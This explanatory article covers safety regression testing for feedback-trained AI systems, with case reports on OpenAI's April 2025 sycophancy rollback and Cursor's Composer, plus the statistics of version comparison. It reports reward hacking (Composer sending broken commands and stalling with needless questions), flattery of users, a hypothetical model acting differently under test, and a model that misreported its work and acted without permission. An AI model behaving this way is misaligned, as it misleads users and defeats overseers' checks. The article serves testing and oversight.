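# Safety regression testing for AI systems that learn from user feedback

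## How AI systems learn from feedback after release, and what a safety regression test checks

A safety regression test checks whether a change to an AI system has made it lose a safety property. The term comes from software engineering, where a regression means that an update broke something that used to work. Programmers guard against regressions by running the same test cases on every new version. For an AI system, the test cases are requests and situations. If last month's version refused to write a phishing email and this month's version writes one, the system has regressed on that case.

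Large language models are the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Their developers have mostly been able to run safety regression tests at a few fixed moments, because a model changed only when they released a new version. Some systems now change much more often because they learn from their users. This learning can change the model itself or the notes the system keeps.

### Weight updates and retained state

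A language model computes its replies from billions of numbers, called weights, which developers set by training. Cursor, a company that sells a code editor with an AI assistant, updates the weights of its coding model, Composer, based on how customers react to it. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes the method, a form of reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model acts, a program gives the action a numerical score (the reward), and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely. Cursor gathers billions of tokens (fragments of words) from live sessions, calculates rewards from what users did after the model acted, and updates the weights. It can release a new version as often as every five hours.

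Retained state, such as ChatGPT's memory, is anything a system stores outside its weights and reuses later. According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, the chatbot can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, and the newer version of memory keeps updating a summary of relevant information about the user. Someone who mentions a nut allergy in March may get different recipes in June, even though the model's weights have not changed. Agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line, may also save skills (procedures that worked once) and whole workflows.

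A developer can test a new set of weights before releasing it to many users at once, but memory differs from user to user and keeps growing after the developer's tests end. The same correction can also affect both. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models unless the user turns that setting off, so a correction stored in a user's memory can also contribute to the weights of a later model.

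### The update loop

*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, uses one notation for both kinds of learning. A(t) is the system at step t, and A(t+1) is the system one step later. A(t) has four parts: the weights, the memory, the tools and skills, and the workflows. The survey defines an agent as self-evolving if its own observations, actions, feedback or records of past work update any of these parts and so change what it does later. A chatbot that only searches a fixed library doesn't meet this definition, because it writes nothing back to the library.

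One turn of the loop starts when A(t) acts, for example by proposing an edit to a user's program. The feedback that follows can be a rating or ordinary behaviour, such as the user keeping the edit, undoing it, or rephrasing the request. In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains on such reactions while it continues to serve users. A second model reads each reaction and votes +1, −1 or 0 on the preceding action. It votes several times, and the majority becomes the reward. A repeated question counts against the action, and a passing software test counts in its favour. When a reaction also indicates what the model should do differently, such as "you should have checked the file first", the second model extracts a short hint. Training then pushes the working model toward the words it would have produced if given that hint.

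The feedback produces a candidate update, which may be new weights, a line in memory or a saved skill. An acceptance rule determines whether the system keeps it. Chen and colleagues distinguish two criteria such a rule can use, an estimate of the update's usefulness and a condition on safety and authorisation. They warn that success on one task does not authorise reusing the lesson everywhere. If the rule rejects every candidate, the system stays the same, so A(t+1) = A(t). Cursor runs each new Composer version through its evaluation suites and releases it if the results show no significant regression. With ChatGPT's memory, users make part of the decision, because they can correct or delete an item after the chatbot has stored it. The changed system then handles the next request, and its behaviour produces the next round of feedback.

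These systems learn from feedback that only approximates what developers want. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that the designers did not intend. For example, Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its model Composer had sent an invalid command to a tool, so a broken command could never earn a bad score. Composer learned to send broken commands on tasks that it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those commands as failures. Reward hacking can also make a model less safe when users reward unsafe or dishonest answers. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update that had made the chatbot flatter its users.

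### Why an evaluation expires

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from a research group at the University of Oxford, gives the basic argument for repeated testing. Developers usually train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it, so the evaluation covers the same model that people use. If the model learns in use, it changes repeatedly, and the original evaluation describes a version that nobody is using any more.

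The post uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, as its example. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware, gives limited help with known security holes and writes secure code by default. After it passes its evaluation, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct a suggestion. Over six months, it might pick up attack techniques from security researchers who discuss them for legitimate reasons, which would make the evaluation's finding about its capabilities out of date. Its refusals might also weaken. Many users who push back with "I'm a security professional" are honest, so the model learns that giving in satisfies users, and over thousands of conversations it becomes less likely to refuse. Or it might learn to recognise the formal, systematic style of a test and behave more carefully during tests than elsewhere, in which case even a new evaluation would be misleading.

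This can all happen without an attacker. Neural networks tend to overwrite old knowledge as they learn new things, a problem called catastrophic forgetting, and a model's safety training is stored in the same weights as everything else it has learned. CodeBot is a thought experiment, though, and the post contains no measurements. Continual learning at scale is also still some way off for the leading models, according to the post. Cursor's practice is somewhere between the two pictures. The company tests each Composer version as a frozen model, but the results may apply to the product for only five hours.

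The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative objects to the obvious remedy, continuous testing, because the tests become part of what the model learns from, and it may learn to pass them without becoming safer. Testers can avoid this by running probes on a snapshot, so that the live system never learns from them. A probe is a test input that the system answers without learning from it, and a snapshot is a frozen copy of the system, or of its memory, at one point in its history. A model may still recognise a probe by its style. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations appear to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

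The Oxford post excludes memory and document retrieval from its concerns because they do not change the weights. It argues that a developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Later work makes this exclusion hard to defend. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that memories of ordinary, harmless tasks can make an agent less safe even though the underlying model stays the same. Deletion can also be incomplete. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a separate memory that came from it.

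### What the tests measure

The best-known safety property is refusal of harmful requests, including those that use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's training. A refusal rate alone means little, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a document on that model's testing, therefore reports the rate of safe responses to harmful requests alongside a measure of helpfulness on legitimate ones, to check for over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Anthropic reports a similar pair of figures for Claude Opus 5.

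Honesty tests look for factual errors and invented claims. Sycophancy tests look for replies that tell users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests. Privacy tests check whether a system passes one person's information to another, or prints a password that it had good reason to read. An improvement in one property can come with a decline in a related one. Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic also found slightly more "wet blanket" replies, meaning discouraging, dismissive or moralising ones.

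A regression suite is a fixed set of such cases that developers run on every version. OpenAI tests Astra this way against jailbreaks it found in earlier testing periods. A suite built from old failures can miss new ones, and training the model on known jailbreaks may raise its score without making it safer more broadly. OpenAI took half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak test from an attacker model that had supplied no training data, which gives some evidence that the improvement extends beyond the attacks Astra was trained on.

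### How testers score an answer

When a question has one right answer, a program can compare the reply with a stored answer, a method called exact match. It costs little to run and scores the same reply the same way every time, but it suits only multiple-choice and short factual questions, and it marks correct answers wrong when they are worded unexpectedly.

Testers can check for leaks by planting marker strings. Al-Tawaha and colleagues put unique strings, called canaries, into configuration and credential files that an agent might properly read while working. They recorded a violation if any canary appeared in the agent's reply, a file it wrote or the log of its tool calls. Testers need to search all three because an agent can leave a password out of its reply and still write it to a log. The method gives a yes-or-no result without requiring judgement, but it misses secrets that the agent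 paraphrases or encodes.

Many safety questions are too open for either method, so testers use a second language model as a judge. Al-Tawaha and colleagues found that their judge agreed with human annotations on about 91% of 855 pairs. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for that model's August versions, describes a grading model with web access that looks for factual errors, partly in conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong.

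An imperfect judge distorts a single score more than a comparison between versions, provided that its error rates stay constant. Suppose a judge catches 91% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 9% of safe ones. If the true rate of unsafe replies rises from 5% to 10%, the measured rate rises from 13.1% to 17.2%. Both measured rates are much too high, but the measured increase of 4.1 points is close to the true increase of 5. The comparison fails if the update changes the style of the replies in a way that affects the judge's errors, or if the testers change the judge between versions. OpenAI cautions that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, and that scores from older system cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones.

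### Three questions about an update

To find out whether a system's behaviour has changed, a tester needs a baseline, which is the version or condition to compare against, and the same probes for both sides. Chen and colleagues recommend making this comparison before accepting an update. The tester runs a fixed set of probes on the current system, A(t), and on the system with the candidate update applied. If the updated system weakens refusals or skips a required confirmation, the tester holds back the update even if the system does its task well. Chen and colleagues also recommend repeating the probes after later updates and comparing the results with a recorded baseline.

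That last step matters because comparing only with the previous version can miss behaviour drift, which is change that builds up over many updates. Suppose each update lowers a refusal rate of about 95% by half a percentage point. A test of 200 prompts would probably not detect a single drop of that size, since the standard error on such a rate is about 1.5 points. After twenty updates the rate would have fallen by ten points, and at Cursor's fastest pace twenty updates take just over four days.

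To tell whether an update caused a change in behavior, a tester needs a control, such as the same model answering the same probe with its memory withheld. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 0.967 for the June version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.901 for the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI called the regression statistically significant, although its online experiments showed no increase in undesirable replies. The two models differ in many ways, so the scores don't show which difference caused the drop. In systems that learn in use, the requests also change, and a run of more sensitive requests can produce more failures without any update.

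**Is the reported improvement real?** An update can raise a score by luck, by reward hacking, or because the developers chose it using the same cases they later measured it on. A held-out test rules out the last of these because its cases played no part in choosing or shaping the update. This matters for safety even when the claimed gain is only in skill, since an update with no real benefit can still weaken the system's refusals or cause it to leak a password.

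## Case reports: feedback-driven updates at OpenAI and Cursor

Most of what outsiders know about the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published four days after the withdrawal began. It is a case report, a developer's description of what went wrong with one product. Cursor has published a shorter case report about two faults that appeared while it was training Composer on user reactions. Cursor argues that real users expose a model's cheating, but OpenAI's users liked a version of ChatGPT that was worse.

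### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the affair. OpenAI had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in a year. For an update, staff often tested many small changes to the training process separately, then combined them in one model and evaluated it for launch.

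During training, several reward signals score each reply on whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The developers decide how much each signal counts.

The April update combined changes that were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The thumbs data probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

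An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A user describes a bad business plan. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With 80% of the weight on the main signal and 20% on user approval, the frank reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. With a 60/40 split, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each moved 20 percentage points of weight from the main signal to user approval would therefore look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make training favour flattery.

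OpenAI ran four kinds of checks before launch. One was an A/B test, which randomly gives some live users the new version while the others keep the old one.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed test sets for maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talk to the model and judge its behaviour | Some testers felt that something was slightly off |
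| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health | Included no test for sycophancy |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | The small group of users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly check for it. The company was also researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. Managers had to choose between good metrics and a few testers' impressions, and they launched the update.

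Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports more bluntly that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns but lost the argument when A/B testing showed that users kept coming back. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (Willison, 2025), a programmer's commentary on OpenAI's account, called overriding such concerns the biggest miss.

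The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot was praising almost any idea and supporting delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

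ChatGPT may have been too sycophantic even before the April update. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (The Star, 2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that in March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. If the version those people used was already too sycophantic, comparing the update with it would have shown only the increase in sycophancy, and the rollback would have removed only that increase.

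### Which change was responsible

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and its employees stressed different causes. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes a model designer, Aidan McLaughlin, who blamed a system message that launched with the update. It also quotes Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, who said the company had not built enough nuance into its use of feedback. In its first statement, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. These explanations could all be true, but they call for different repairs. A company can rewrite a system message in minutes, but fixing a fault in the rewards requires retraining.

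The A/B test compared the old model with one that had all three changes, so it could not show which change or combination caused the problem. Three changes give eight possible combinations, counting the old model with none of them. Testing the old model, each change alone, and all three together covers five. Testing the other three, which each combine two changes, would help show whether a particular pair was enough to cause the problem. OpenAI had also seen stored memories make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. Comparing responses with and without stored memories can test for one directly. Training experiments with simulated users can isolate the effect of rewarding a model for user approval.

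The case shows that a feedback-driven update can do well on offline evaluations and A/B tests and still make a model less safe. The missing check was a launch test for sycophancy. The case provides little evidence of how often this happens, because without such a test OpenAI could have missed smaller increases in earlier updates, and a company has little reason to publish an account of a fault that its customers never noticed.

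### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

OpenAI said in May 2025 that it would:

- treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is imprecise and the A/B results are good;
- add an optional "alpha" phase in which volunteers give feedback before a release;
- give more weight to spot checks and interactive testing;
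- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and add sycophancy tests to the launch process;
- test more thoroughly whether its models follow the Model Spec;
- announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

Its first statement had also promised to collect and use feedback in a way that gave heavy weight to long-term satisfaction.

Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) included sycophancy tests. The company had scored replies for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the slower "thinking" model 0.040 (lower is better). In early A/B tests, the main GPT-5 model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying ones.

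These comparisons used a later GPT-4o as the baseline, so the figures don't measure how bad the withdrawn version was. Training on a sycophancy score can also teach a model to score well without becoming less sycophantic. The A/B figures are somewhat better evidence than the fixed test because they come from a random sample of replies to real users. OpenAI also continued to learn from users. It continuously trained GPT-5's router, the component that chooses which model answers a request, on signals such as which replies users preferred and when they switched models.

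OpenAI took longer to introduce tests for emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced one test for unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT and another for conversations with users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI ran both on the model it had released in August, before the tests existed. That model's replies did not break OpenAI's policies 50.7% of the time on the emotional reliance test and 27.3% of the time on the mental health test. The October update raised these figures to 97.6% and 92.6%.

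OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores are not failure rates in ordinary use. This choice of cases also makes an older model look worse and leaves a new one plenty of room to improve. The scores still show that the August model had passed its launch review with serious weaknesses that the review had no test for, much as GPT-4o had in April.

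OpenAI has at least sometimes kept its promise to describe known limitations. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports slight regressions on emotional reliance in both new models and on mental health in one of them. OpenAI released both models anyway and said it would keep investigating.

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, relays Wall Street Journal reporting that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but was not always honest about what it had done and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. Neither report attributes these faults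 to user feedback. The decision is evidence that OpenAI will now withhold a more capable model because of how it behaves, which it declined to do in April 2025.

### Cursor's training on live users

Cursor trains Composer on its customers' reactions because simulated customers are a poor substitute. A developer can quite faithfully reproduce the computer a coding model works on, but the person giving the instructions is much harder to imitate. Another problem with simulation is that the model sometimes detects that it is in a fake environment and tries tricks to earn a better reward, according to Cursor's research lead, Federico Cassano, in Sequoia Capital's podcast *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

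The five-hour cycle also serves a technical purpose by keeping the feedback close to the version the company is about to adjust. Jackson and colleagues write that older feedback makes training harder and more likely to push a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. Even fresh feedback is noisy, so each update needs a large batch.

Cursor (Jackson et al.) reported A/B results for Composer 1.5 in March 2026. Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. The report gives no margins of error for these figures, and none of them measures safety. A user may keep an edit because it works, without noticing that it leaves a database open to intruders.

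### Broken commands and unnecessary questions

Composer developed a habit of sending broken commands because Cursor discarded the training examples that contained them. The habit plausibly developed on tasks that Composer usually fails. A genuine attempt at such a task tends to earn a negative reward, so training makes genuine attempts less likely. Training never makes broken commands less likely in this way, because examples containing them are discarded. Since the probabilities of everything Composer might do must add up to one, broken commands take up a larger share as genuine attempts become rarer. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Jackson and colleagues do not explain how they discovered the problem.

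Another fault was harder to recognise because it involved clarifying questions, which Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made. A risky edit could bring a penalty, but a question produced no code and therefore no penalty. Composer began deferring risky edits by asking questions, and nothing in the reward function penalised asking too many. Without a correction, Composer would have edited less and less. Cursor's staff caught the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the editing rate stabilised.

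Avoiding risky edits could also improve the figures Cursor reported from its A/B test. If a model attempts only easy edits, a larger share of them will survive, and if it asks a short question instead of doing a long piece of work, it may respond faster. Cursor's account doesn't indicate that this produced the gains for Composer 1.5. But testers who track how well a model's edits turn out also need to track how often it makes them, just as they need to measure over-refusal alongside the refusal rate.

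### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues concede that training on a live product gives a model more opportunities to cheat, but they argue that the cheating is more likely to be caught. In a simulation, a cheating model gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the problem. Real users trying to get work done are less likely to tolerate it. Each attempted hack then amounts to a bug report, and if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model.

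That last step is true by definition, but its condition can fail, as Cursor's own examples show. The training system discarded the examples with broken commands and did not penalize needless questions. User reactions therefore did not correct either fault through the reward, and engineers had to change the rules.

OpenAI's case is worse for Cursor's argument because the users themselves gave the wrong signal. The two cases probably differ because of what users can check. A programmer can see that code doesn't run, whatever the assistant says about it, but someone told that a bad plan is brilliant may not find out otherwise until months after pressing thumbs-up. Code can also fail in ways that users don't notice for a long time, such as security holes, so Cursor's argument is stronger for code that crashes than for code that is unsafe.

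ZenML's *Reinforcement learning for code generation and agent based development tools* summarises a discussion in which Cursor's team worried that thumbs ratings over-represent the people who bother to click and may not reflect whether the task succeeded. The team also discussed tracking whether code stays in place, whether users switch to another model and whether they leave the product. Code that stays in place is a fairly concrete sign of success, but user retention is a more doubtful one, since OpenAI had counted users' return to ChatGPT in the April update's favour.

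Users eventually exposed OpenAI's fault. Their complaints described what was wrong, which a total of thumbs-up ratings cannot do, and came from ChatGPT's whole audience instead of a small test group. Cursor's claim therefore has some merit, provided that somebody reads the complaints and can act on them quickly. OpenAI took about three days from the start of the rollout to recognise the problem. At Cursor's fastest pace, a company would release about 14 new versions in that time, each trained on feedback from users of the faulty ones.

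### What an A/B test can miss

An A/B test assigns users at random, so it gives good evidence that an update caused a difference between the two groups. But it covers only the outcomes the developer chooses to measure, and only for as long as it runs. OpenAI measured approval and usage. The sycophancy in the April update was obvious enough that a small test would probably have caught it if anyone had scored the replies for it.

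Rarer harms are hard to detect even with the right measure. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a dangerous reply and an update doubles the rate. With 100,000 conversations in each group, a tester would expect 10 dangerous replies from the old version and 20 from the new one. That gap is about 1.8 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. This assumes a perfect judge. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, each group gets about 1,000 false alarms, and chance variation in that number can easily hide a difference of 10.

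OpenAI ran into this problem when it began measuring unsafe replies in its A/B tests. For GPT-5.1, it warned that the results had wide error bars because such replies were extremely rare and the tests relatively small. OpenAI continues to measure after launch to get more precise figures, but by then any regression has reached the public.

Offline tests avoid the shortage of cases by concentrating on hard ones. OpenAI's typically use very long conversations in which an earlier model has already behaved badly, and the new model has to respond. Offline and A/B tests can disagree. GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor on the offline test of emotional reliance, but the A/B test showed an improvement with high statistical confidence. Both results may be right, since the new model could have been better for most users and slightly worse for those already deep in an unhealthy conversation.

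## Before-and-after comparison of model versions

An offline comparison of two versions needs no live users, so a developer can finish it before release. The regressions it can find depend on which requests the suite contains and how the developer compares the two sets of replies.

### Building a regression suite

A suite usually starts with a fixed core of cases. In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, Zhou (2026) fills this core with the product's main uses and with failures that testers have already seen. Zhou's example is an assistant that answers questions about software for running clinical trials. Its core might include a routine question about scheduling patient visits and a request for medical advice that an earlier version should have declined. The developer checks each reply against a rule, such as "gives the right range of dates", rather than against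 the old wording.

*Alteron* (2026), a tool for testing text classifiers, guards against accidental edits to its test set by storing a hash, a digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a case. In a trial on three successive updates of one classifier, the tool flagged 16 behavioural regressions, 11 of them serious enough to block a release.

Zhou sorts test cases by six kinds of risk: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and deliberate misuse. Sorting matters because total failures can fall while one kind of risk gets worse. For example, in a suite with 900 general cases and 100 privacy cases, an update might cut general failures from 45 to 30 but raise privacy failures from 2 to 10. Total failures would fall from 47 to 40, even though the system would fail privacy cases five times as often.

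A frozen core also goes out of date as users ask for new things and attackers find new tricks. Zhou recommends regular red teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave, and adding successful attacks to the suite. In *RADE*, a conceptual paper on running language models safely, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) call for testing every update on both a persistent set and a fresh set that reflects how requests have changed. The developer needs to run both versions on the fresh set, because a worse score than last month's may only mean that this month's requests were harder.

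A model can pass a safety test because it isn't capable enough to do the damage. *V³AST-Bench* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by pairing each of 212 risky programming tasks with a harmless twin that needs similar work. In one risky task, the agent should refuse to merge a code change because a required check has failed, while in the twin the check passes and merging is fine. A risky task counts towards the safety score only if the agent completes its twin in all four attempts.

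### Why reported failures are not enough

Users' complaints are the easiest source of test cases. *Stop Reactively Patching Your Model Every Time* (Chang, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from the chip company NVIDIA, argues against relying on them as the main way to maintain an AI system. Its example is a fatal crash in 2023, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck that had its lights on. No similar crashes were reported afterwards, so Chang and colleagues infer that Tesla had patched that specific fault. In 2025, a self-driving Tesla knocked down child-sized dummies near a parked school bus. Chang and colleagues think both cases share an underlying fault, a failure to stop for public service vehicles when pedestrians are likely to be nearby.

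The coupon collector's problem also provides a mathematical argument that user reports reveal fewer new failures over time. Suppose 1,000 different situations make a model fail, and each report reveals one of them at random. Early reports nearly always reveal something new. Once developers know about half of the situations, half of the reports are repeats, and the last unknown situation takes 1,000 reports on average to turn up. Finding the first 500 takes about 690 reports, while finding all 1,000 takes about 7,500.

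If there are M failing situations and each attempted repair works with probability p, the expected number of rounds is (M/p) × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M). With M = 1,000 and p = 0.5, that is about 15,000 rounds. If the situations fall into 100 groups, each with a common cause, and developers try to repair a whole group at a time, M falls to 100. The expected number is then about 5,200 rounds, even if group repairs work only one time in ten.

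The model makes both methods look better than they would in practice, since it assumes that all failures are equally likely to appear and that repairs never break anything else. Regression tests exist because repairs sometimes do break other things. Chang and colleagues accept that fixing reported errors may be enough when the possible errors are few and easy to list, or when they have no common causes. They also leave open the hardest step, which is finding the right groups.

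User complaints miss some safety regressions, because someone who asked for malware and got it has no reason to complain. Complaints are still a useful starting point. A developer who receives one about a flattering reply to a business plan can write further test cases about a risky medical decision, a weak essay and a family quarrel, to check whether the model flatters users more generally.

### Measuring how much has changed

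With a suite in place, a developer can start by counting how many outcomes differ between two versions. Abbas and colleagues define a drift statistic:

D(t, t+1) = Pr[g(t, x) ≠ g(t+1, x)]

Here x is a request drawn at random from those the system receives, and g(t, x) is the kind of outcome version t produces, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. D is the probability that two successive versions produce different kinds of outcome for the same request. The developer estimates D on the regression suite. If 16 out of 500 outcomes differ, the estimate is 3.2%.

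The statistic has limitations, as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge. It counts improvements and regressions alike, so a developer can use a high value only to identify which requests to inspect. It also misses changes in content. If the old version answered a question about drug doses correctly and the new one answers it dangerously, both count as "answered" and D doesn't change. Random variation is another problem. A model that refuses a certain request half the time will give different outcomes in half of all pairs of runs, so a developer should also measure how often the old version's outcomes differ between runs.

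The average score is a poor substitute for comparing individual cases. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied "negative flips", questions that a model answered correctly before an update and incorrectly after it. For example, when asked for the loudest animal on Earth, Qwen 2.5 answered "blue whale" and its successor answered "howler monkey". They tested whether easily computed signals, such as the new model's confidence or how much its word probabilities had changed, could predict which answers would flip. The best signal varied with the task and the pair of models. They measured accuracy on small open models, but if the same holds for safety, a developer can't use one such signal to decide which cases to skip.

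Cacioli (2026) shows in *Beyond the Mean* that a small change in overall score can hide many changes on individual questions. He asked two versions of Meta's Llama model the same 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. The newer version scored 1.6 points higher overall, but it reliably improved on 11.0% of the questions and reliably worsened on 10.3%. Comparing a single run of each version missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it did show were within the range of noise.

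A test suite made up only of the old version's failures will tend to overstate the new version's improvement. In Cacioli's data, 163 of the questions that the older Llama had nearly always got wrong reliably improved and none got worse, while 105 of those it had nearly always got right got worse and none improved. Part of this is regression towards the mean, since a score near zero has little room to fall. The developer can reduce this bias by running both versions afresh several times and including cases that the old version passed.

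### The paired comparison

The following invented results come from running two versions on the same 500 prompts.

| | New version safe | New version unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Old version safe** | 464 | 12 |
| **Old version unsafe** | 4 | 20 |

The rate of unsafe replies has risen from 4.8% (24 of 500 prompts) to 6.4% (32 of 500). To judge whether this increase is due to chance, a tester can use the sign test on the 16 prompts whose outcome changed. The test leaves out the other 484 because both versions had the same outcome on them, so they don't show the direction of change.

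If the update had made no difference to safety, each changed prompt would be equally likely to have changed in either direction, like a coin toss. The chance of 12 or more heads in 16 tosses is 2,517 in 65,536, or about 0.038. That is below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the tester has reasonable evidence of a regression. This is a one-sided test because it checks only whether safety has got worse, and the tester has to choose it before seeing the results. A two-sided test would give about 0.077.

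Pairing the results by prompt makes the comparison more sensitive. If the tester had given each version a different random set of 500 prompts and found the same two rates, the one-sided p-value would be about 0.14, because one set might have contained harder prompts. The sign test assumes that the prompts are independent. If the 12 new failures come from rewordings of the same jailbreak, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to 12.

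### When a test finds no difference

If 6 prompts instead became unsafe and 4 became safe, the one-sided p-value would be 0.38, and a developer might report "no significant difference". This wouldn't show that the update is safe. The measured increase would be 0.4 percentage points, but the data would be compatible with an increase of up to about 1.4 points (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). A smaller test would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so treating "not significant" as a pass gives developers a reason to test less.

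A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. Before the test, the developer sets a margin, the largest acceptable increase in unsafe replies. The update passes only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below the margin. With a margin of 1 point, the update above fails because the interval extends to 1.4 points. With ten times as many prompts and the same proportions, 60 worse and 40 better, the upper limit falls to about 0.7 points and the update passes. The increase would also be statistically significant under the sign test, with a p-value of about 0.03. The two results are compatible because safety has probably got slightly worse, but by less than the margin.

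Statistics can't determine how large the margin should be. On a service that handles a million sensitive requests a day, a margin of 1 percentage point allows up to 10,000 more unsafe replies daily. A developer may reasonably accept that increase for mildly unhelpful replies but refuse it for advice on suicide.

Sometimes a test finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 500 prompts with no failures, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.6%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. The limit applies only to the kind of request in the test, so it is weak evidence about harm aimed at a few users whose requests look different.

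### How slow drift passes every check

Checks that compare each version only with the previous one can miss gradual drift in behaviour, even when the developer measures every rate exactly. For example, suppose a model gives unsafe replies to 2% of sensitive requests, and the rule allows an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points over the previous version. If each update adds 0.3 points, every update passes while the unsafe reply rate keeps rising.

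| Version | Unsafe rate | Change from previous version | Change from original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0% | – | – |
| After update 1 | 2.3% | +0.3, passes | +0.3, passes |
| After update 2 | 2.6% | +0.3, passes | +0.6, fails |
| After update 10 | 5.0% | +0.3, passes | +3.0, fails |
| After update 20 | 8.0% | +0.3, passes | +6.0, fails |

All 20 updates pass when each version is compared with the previous one, but the unsafe rate quadruples over the series. The second update fails when it is compared with the original version under the same tolerance. The original therefore has to remain a baseline as long as the product keeps changing. Comparison with the previous version is still useful because it shows which update caused a sudden change.

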